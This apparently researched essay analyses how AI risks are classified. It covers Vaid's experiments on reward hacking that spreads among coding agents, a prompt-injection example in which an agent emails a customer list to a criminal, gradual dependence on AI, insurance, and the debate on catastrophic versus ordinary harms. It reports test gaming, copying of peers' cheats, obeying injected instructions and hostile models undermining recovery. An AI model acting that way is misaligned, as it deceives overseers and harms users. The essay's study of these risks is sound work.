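Testing models one at a time can miss faults that appear only in groups. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on how cheating passes between AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools and little supervision. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round.

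Each agent had to write a program to solve a problem. One of the program's tests contained a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass them all. The instructions prohibited writing code aimed at particular tests and required agents to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it made its program produce the faulty test's wrong answer.

Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams of 4 or 16 that shared a file of one another's work, 33% cheated in the first round, when the file was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When the instructions included that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams whose instructions left it out.

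Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in the file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the file also cheated. When agents also saw a note that an audit had reversed an earlier acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%.

Warnings from honest agents worked best before the cheat had been approved:

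| What agents saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Warning, and a cheat with no label | 20% |
| Warning, and a cheat marked as accepted | 82% |

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours. One agent in each network cheated in every round by design, and 64 others always submitted honest code. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share was 12%. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Some of that gap may be because neighbours faced the same problem and some problems are easier to cheat on. However, the smaller experiments, in which Vaid controlled what each agent saw, also suggest that seeing others cheat makes agents more likely to cheat.

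The cheating did not always persist. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty file. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

The original fault was technological, a wrong answer in a test, but it spread much as rule-breaking spreads among people who see others get away with it. Vaid thinks agents took the word "accepted" as permission. They may also have used the file as a recipe, since it showed code that passed when every honest attempt had failed, and most agents copied even a cheat marked as rejected. Vaid recommends accepting work only after hidden tests, which makes sense if permission is the problem. If the recipe is the problem, the remedy is to delete rejected cheats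 from the file, which Vaid has not yet tested.

Both remedies change how the team works without changing the models. An engineer who thought of cheating only as a malfunction in one model might retrain that model and miss these remedies. Few lists of AI risks would prompt the engineer to look at the team, since Slattery and colleagues found that only 7% of the lists they reviewed included risks from interacting AI systems.

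The results may not apply to other settings. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and about 16,000 of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, but that result is still compatible with a true cheating rate of about 3.5%, or nine cheats in a network of 256 agents.

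### Gradual dependence on AI

Institutions can also lose control without any model misbehaving. A benefits office might let AI draft its decisions. If the drafts are good, the office might stop training caseworkers, and ten years later nobody there could tell whether a refusal was right. The origin is mostly societal, because the harm comes from reasonable staffing decisions. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, counts this kind of dependence as a systemic risk and wants public bodies to classify each use of AI partly by how easily they could reverse an error.

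An AI company can do little about this, since the hazard is a product that works well. Chin similarly argues that most of the precautions against gradual loss of control have to come from the people who use the AI. But there are thousands of them, and each office's decision seems harmless by itself.

Some evidence on how dependence develops comes from a 2025 study of experienced doctors at four Polish clinics who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, they found growths in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so something else may have caused the drop.

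Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices, many of them because a faulty accounting system called Horizon showed money missing. Horizon wasn't AI, but the Post Office trusted it over its own staff for years, and an organization could trust a faulty AI system in the same way.

Dependence that grows slowly can also fail suddenly. Chin cites the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped wipe almost $1 trillion off American share prices before they rebounded, all in less than half an hour. Traders had been handing decisions to algorithms for years. A risk register that lists dependence only as a chronic risk would leave out sudden failures like this one.

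Cassandra is the nearest class for dependence on AI, because some dependence is almost certain and the harm comes late, but the class adds very little here. Klinke and Renn assumed that experts know the damage will be great, and in this case they don't. People became worse at mental arithmetic after calculators arrived, for example, with no great harm. Raising public awareness, the advice for Cassandra risks, is also less useful than having staff handle some cases without AI every month, as pilots practise flying by hand.

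### A pandemic that AI makes worse or better

Natural risks hardly appear in lists of AI risks, but AI can change the effects of a natural hazard. The UK Government's guide gives a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen a 5% to 25% chance in the next five years and its highest rating for impact. A virus from a bat would be natural in origin even if AI-written rumours persuaded people to refuse the vaccine.

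AI could also help someone start a pandemic. Chin describes the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people in the United States and infected 17 others. Investigators concluded that the sender had expert knowledge and sophisticated laboratory equipment. AI could supply some of that knowledge, though an attacker would still need the equipment.

AI might help contain an outbreak by detecting it sooner or by designing drugs and vaccines. The benefit depends on which steps are slow. In January 2020 Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within about two days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence, but American regulators did not authorise it until December. Faster trials and manufacturing would have saved months, compared with at most two days from a faster design.

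Some invented numbers show how the effects could combine. Suppose that the chance of a natural pandemic is 10% over five years, and that AI cuts the deaths from any pandemic by a fifth but adds a 1% chance of an engineered one. If both kinds would otherwise be equally deadly, expected deaths fall by 12%. If the engineered one would be ten times as deadly, they rise by 60%. The overall effect of AI depends mostly on the risk from engineered pandemics, which the long record of natural outbreaks does little to help estimate.

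As with Covid-19, the origin of an outbreak matters mainly for prevention, since checks on who orders synthetic DNA can stop an attacker but can't stop a virus passing naturally from bats to people. The origin matters much less for the response, and the British government prepares for consequences that many risks share, whatever their cause.

### Can anyone insure against AI?

Beck's test, whether private insurers will cover a danger, gives as unstable a result for AI as it did for terrorism. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, began offering optional clauses that let insurers exclude generative AI harms from ordinary business liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for almost any use of AI. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Berkley, AIG and Great American had asked American regulators for permission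 to exclude AI claims, though AIG said it had no plans to exclude them yet.

Other insurers were selling new cover at the same time. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pay out when an AI product makes costly mistakes. Early in 2026 ElevenLabs, which makes artificial voices, announced insurance for its AI agents after they went through thousands of simulated attacks and errors.

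An exclusion may be the first step towards a separate insurance product. In 2014, American insurers received standard wording for excluding data breaches from general policies, and companies around the world now spend roughly $15 billion a year on separate cyber insurance.

Insurers seem to worry less about where AI harm comes from than about how many claims could arrive at once. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not an error by an AI provider that caused losses at 10,000 companies. If one shop's chatbot promises the wrong refund, the loss is limited to that shop, but a flaw in a model that many shops use could cause losses at all of them together.

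The largest AI companies have trouble buying enough insurance. According to the *Financial Times*, OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million in cover for AI risks by October 2025, though one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one copyright case. Even $300 million is less than a third of the $1 billion in property damage that counts as catastrophic under California's law. Insurers will therefore probably cover only the first part of a large loss, as they do with nuclear power.

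Origin can still decide whether an insurer pays. In 2017 a malicious program called NotPetya, which the American government attributed to the Russian military, spread around the world and disabled computers at the drug company Merck. Merck claimed $1.4 billion, and its insurers refused to pay because their policies excluded acts of war. A New Jersey appeals court ruled for Merck in 2023, and the parties settled the next year. Since 2023, Lloyd's has required standalone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously damage a country's ability to function. If an AI agent carries out a similar attack, a victim's payout may depend on who directed the agent, which could take years to prove.

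### When the label changes a decision

Intent is the part of origin that most often changes how officials treat a risk. The British register estimates the likelihood of attacks over two years and of accidents over five, because attackers change their methods quickly. This is sensible, but it can make an accident look more likely than an attack with the same yearly chance. If each has a 2% chance of happening in any year, the accident has a 9.6% chance over five years and the attack a 4% chance over two, so the accident falls into a higher band on the government's chart. A minister comparing them should convert both to yearly figures first.

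A risk's other traits are often a better guide to how to respond than its origin. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) recommend quick containment for harms that are frequent and spread fast, and long-term monitoring for those that build up slowly. For harms that could be widespread and hard to reverse, they recommend tests and limits before release, and a way to shut the system down. Cyberattacks, gradual dependence and loss of control can then each be handled differently without first being classified as technological or societal.

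In other cases the label hardly affects what should be done. Suppose a criminal hides an instruction in a web page, and a company's AI agent reads the page and emails him the customer list. This is malicious use because the criminal intended it, a malfunction because the agent obeyed the wrong person, and, in the repository's terms, a security flaw. Whichever label is used, the company should stop the agent from reading strangers' web pages while it has access to customer records. The label matters more to a court, which may have to divide the blame among the criminal, the company and the model's developer.

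## Whether AI catastrophe should be separated from other AI harms

An AI company could ask one team to deal with leaked customer lists, biased hiring tools and the possible loss of control over a model, or it could give loss of control to a separate team with its own budget. Governments and research funders face a similar choice. People who want a separate category mostly argue from the outcome, because nobody could reverse the worst catastrophes. Their opponents mostly argue from the causes, because a catastrophe might grow out of ordinary harms. Both sides can be right, since ordinary harms could lead to an irreversible catastrophe.

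### Harm that nobody can learn from

*The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter by Grey and Segerie (2025), calls a risk catastrophic if it affects about a tenth of humanity but people could eventually recover, and existential if they never could. Societies can learn from a catastrophe after it has done terrible harm, but they have to prevent an existential disaster from happening at all.

A general list of AI harms may obscure catastrophic risks. Grey and Segerie cite a database of more than 1,000 AI incidents, which include car crashes and unfair lending decisions. Human extinction can never appear in it. An agency that ranked its work by recorded incidents would therefore always put extinction last, however probable it was.

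One reply is that people can learn from small failures before they trust AI with anything important. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue this in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. They discuss the "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary AI that is told to make paperclips and takes over the world's resources to do so. They argue that long before that happened, a robot told to fetch paperclips quickly would have tried to steal them, and its owners would have shut it down.

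*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a response by the AI Futures Project, which expects much faster progress, objects that the least careful organisations set the pace. It cites the chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an update in July 2025. Its developer briefly took it down and then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it questions.

Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right about most hospitals and banks, but one careless company could cause a catastrophe. Small failures are useful lessons only if models behave the same way when they have more power, and models have become better at recognising tests. The argument for a separate category is therefore strongest for failures that would not show up on a small scale.

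Narayanan and Kapoor also call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend, a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could resolve the uncertainty. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 seemed to have about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The AI Futures Project rejects giving such risks low priority. The asteroid example supports its view, because astronomers observed YR4 with large telescopes while the danger was still speculative and nearly ruled out an impact within weeks. Narayanan and Kapoor also want more research on AI risks, so the disagreement is mainly about what to do before the results arrive.

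### The case against a separate category

In June 2023, *Nature* published an editorial telling people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" and calling fearful stories about existential risk unconstructive. *Big bang, low bar* responds that the larger the possible harm, the less evidence anyone should need before taking it seriously. This principle is a good reason to investigate a danger, but it doesn't determine how much a government should spend on it. Like other worst-case rules, it is also hard to apply when a precaution carries dangers of its own.

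Another objection is that the categories overlap. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026) concludes that AI "doesn't simply introduce a new category of risk" but changes the speed, scale and interaction of existing risks. If so, a team that studied only AI catastrophe might miss weak power grids or hostile governments that would make such a catastrophe possible.

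### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh gives the most detailed account of how ordinary harms could end in catastrophe. She distinguishes two routes to catastrophe. In a decisive catastrophe, a superintelligent AI causes one abrupt event that destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, as in her main example, the paperclip maximizer. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

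The accumulative route has five steps:

1. Many different AI systems cause local damage, such as fraud, job losses and false news.
2. The damage spreads through the links between the economy, politics and the armed forces.
3. Disruptions from different sources meet and make one another worse.
4. Society becomes less able to repair itself, so each new disruption is more likely to add to the instability.
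5. A shock pushes the weakened society past a threshold, and it collapses for good.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imagined 2040 in which automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs. Deepfakes have made public debate almost impossible, governments watch everyone, and the richest 0.1% own more than 70% of the world's wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents, markets crash, and people riot. Distrust hinders the response, AI systems fail in hospitals, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

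### Do the smaller harms compound?

The first step is well supported, since AI already causes fraud and other local damage. The second is plausible, because failures do spread through connected systems. In August 2003, power line faults in Ohio and a bug in a control room's alarm software led to a blackout that affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. But connections also help systems recover. Most of those people had electricity again within two days, partly because engineers could draw power from neighbouring areas that had not lost it.

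The third and fourth steps decide whether harms compound or merely add up. A simple invented model shows the difference. Score a country's backlog of unrepaired damage, B, from 0 to 100, where 100 means that essential services have stopped for good. AI adds new damage every year, and the country repairs part of the backlog. With steady repair, it always fixes a quarter. With weakening repair, the damage also hurts the people and institutions that do the repairing:

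share repaired each year = ¼ × (1 − B/100)

At a backlog of 20 points, the country repairs a fifth of it, or 4 points, each year. The backlog stops growing when yearly repairs equal new damage.

| New damage per year | Backlog with steady repair | Backlog with weakening repair | Sudden shock that would then cause collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | settles at 16 | settles at 20 | more than 60 points |
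| 6 points | settles at 24 | settles at 40 | more than 20 points |
| 7 points | settles at 28 | never settles | none needed |

The last column shows the results for weakening repair. When yearly damage rises by half, from 4 points to 6, the largest shock the country can survive falls by two-thirds. At 7 points, the country collapses without any shock, because it can never repair more than 6.25 points a year. With steady repair, the same harms leave the country worse off but stable.

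Real societies show both patterns. A benefits office that stops training caseworkers because it relies on AI becomes less able to repair harm. But harm can also prompt people to build better defences. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, also by Kapoor and Narayanan, describes how computer worms caused billions of dollars in damage. Companies responded with safer browsers, faster updates and rewards for people who reported flaws. An attack that would have been devastating in 2001 might fail today because companies learned from earlier ones.

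The same harm can make people more resistant to some later harms and more vulnerable to others. Someone who has seen many deepfakes may be harder to fool with the next one, but also slower to believe a genuine flood warning. Whether AI harms compound therefore has to be settled case by case, and Kasirzadeh doesn't claim to have settled it. She calls for computer simulations and for ways to detect when a society is approaching a threshold, but leaves it to other work to determine where that threshold is. Her remark that there is "no inherent reason" to find the accumulative route less plausible than the decisive one is fair, but it isn't evidence for either.

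The fifth step is the weakest. In Kasirzadeh's theory a modest shock could be enough, but the shock in her scenario is a simultaneous attack on three continents, which would be a disaster even in a healthy society. The collapse must also be permanent. She answers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity by arguing that the modern world is far more connected, as Covid-19 showed. But the world recovered from Covid-19, so it showed only how fast and far a crisis can spread. Grey and Segerie also note that researchers have judged a collapse with no recovery extremely unlikely.

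Gradual harm could more easily become permanent if society does not collapse. A government could slowly acquire AI that can read every message and replace soldiers who might refuse orders. If it then abolished elections, its opponents might have no way to remove it, even though people still had food and electricity. Grey and Segerie list concentration of power among the accumulative risks for this kind of reason. Kasirzadeh also allows a weaker reading of her theory, in which the accumulated harm is catastrophic but not existential, and this reading is easier to defend.

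Narayanan and Kapoor say their concerns are closer to accumulative than to decisive risk. But they doubt that accumulative harms would be existential, and they think Kasirzadeh relies too much on cyberattackers and other villains. They worry more about companies and governments that use AI in their own interests and so increase inequality or weaken the press.

Kasirzadeh's distinction is about causes, so it is compatible with the case for treating irreversible outcomes separately, but it undermines the idea that a separate team could study those outcomes without looking at ordinary harms. She recommends central control of the most advanced AI to guard against decisive risks, somewhat like the control of nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, she wants regulators in each sector to share data, as financial regulators do to detect threats to the whole banking system.

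### Does talk of extinction distract people?

*Nature*'s editors worried that talk of doomsday would draw attention away from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this with 10,800 people across three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. The samples were balanced for gender and ideology.

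Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, one group about AI as an existential threat, another about its immediate harms and the third about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the tone would be the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

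The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines changed ratings of immediate harms, compared with reading nothing. A negative number would support the distraction argument.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
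|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | first | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-values are adjusted because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if no headline had any effect, about three of 69 tests would look significant at the usual 5% level by chance.

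Only one result supports the distraction argument. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, which narrowly missed significance after the adjustment. There was no such fall in the third experiment. Its published figures imply a 95% range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as 0.42 is unlikely, though a small one is possible. In every group of the third experiment, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

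The forum post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* takes the study as proof that the distraction claim is false. The post's conclusion and title both overstate the evidence. If the worries were complements, reading about one danger would increase concern about the other, and only the first experiment clearly found this.

A survey also can't show what happens to budgets or laws. A ministry can't spend the same money on both extinction risk and biased hiring, even if a person can worry about both at once. Participants also read five headlines once and answered immediately, while a minister may hear warnings from the same advisers for years. To test the distraction argument on governments, researchers would have to compare how governments spent money and legislative time before and after existential risk became prominent.

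The examples so far are mixed. In 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* also dropped bias and privacy. But within about two weeks in 2025, California's governor signed both the state's law on catastrophic AI risk and another on chatbots that talk to suicidal users. None of these cases shows what would have happened if nobody had talked about extinction.

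Warnings about extinction may also fail to move people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, even a campaigner who cares mainly about extinction has a reason to talk about ordinary harms.

### Resilience, and who would be left to recover

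In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026) announced a research organisation called STABL. They accept that AI will transform society and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think people and organisations will change more slowly. They want many defences against AI risks, and making models pursue the right goals is only one of them. They call resilience the most neglected defence and say that it "must become central".

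Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that a model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether the user is selling shoes or trying to steal passwords. Making the model refuse would block honest sellers, so they favor improving email filters, which stop fraudulent messages whoever wrote them. They define resilience as acting before harm occurs to limit the damage later. This includes making it less likely that a shock, such as the theft of a powerful model, does any harm at all.

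Kapoor and colleagues also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If criminals can download a model that is a few months behind the best one, restricting the best one delays them by only a few months. A hospital gains little from that delay unless it uses the time to fix its software.

An obvious reply is that resilience requires survivors who can recover. Backups help a hospital only if someone is there to restore them, and compensation is worthless if everyone is dead. Unlike a tornado, a hostile AI system trying to stay in control might also attack the recovery itself, for example by destroying spare generators.

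This reply is correct about recovery, but it doesn't apply to all of resilience. Securing a power grid so that an escaped model can't break into it helps before there is any damage to recover from. In the terms of Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, it lowers the chance that an event becomes a global catastrophe, which reduces the risk of extinction even if no one would survive such a catastrophe. However, the reply does show that resilience can't replace efforts to stop a dangerous system from being built or released. How much resilience can contribute also depends on how quickly it can be put in place. In 2025, the AI Futures Project expected AI to begin rapidly improving itself within two to ten years, and many institutions take that long to replace a computer system.

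Resilience is also hard to organise. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have done little to build it because it needs new laws, funding and cooperation between many agencies. Restricting a few AI companies is simpler and puts the burden on the firms that create the risk.

### Measures for one class of harm or both

Narayanan and Kapoor divide resilience measures into those that help no matter what AI turns out to be like and those that could backfire if it becomes superintelligent. The table extends this division to other measures.

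| Measure | Ordinary and gradual harms | Sudden loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing software flaws in hospitals and power grids | helps | helps |
| Incident reports and protection for whistleblowers | helps | helps, if there are warning signs |
| Keeping staff who can work without AI | helps | helps if the AI fails or has to be shut down, less if it is hostile |
| Bias audits and support for people who lose their jobs | helps | little direct effect |
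| Tests for deception and escape, and secure storage of models | some effect | helps |
| Publishing powerful models for anyone to use | may help, through competition and better defences | may make control harder |
| Allowing only a few licensed companies to build powerful models | may hurt, by concentrating power | may help |

The first three measures deserve priority because people who disagree about extinction can support them for different reasons. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that American operators of critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than anyone can protect against the risks. A water company that can still run its pumps by hand is safer from both a faulty update and an attack. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes indicators of a country's vulnerability and resilience to advanced AI. These could help a government decide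 which weakness to address first.

Bias audits and escape tests each address mainly one class of harm, so separate budgets make sense for them. An agency with a single budget would be tempted to spend it all on harms that people already complain about, leaving nothing for preventing an extinction that hasn't happened. A small protected fund for irreversible harms would prevent this, and protecting the money for bias audits would keep it from being diverted to catastrophic risk. The teams should still share their incident reports, because a case of a model deceiving a customer may be the best available evidence about models that could deceive their developers.

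The last two measures are the hardest to decide on because they may reduce one class of harm while increasing the other. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously favour publishing models and want governments to be ready to change course. Changing course works badly if a published model turns out to be dangerous, because nobody can recall the copies. A company could instead give hospitals, software makers and other defenders access some months before the public, then decide whether to publish the model after seeing what they find.
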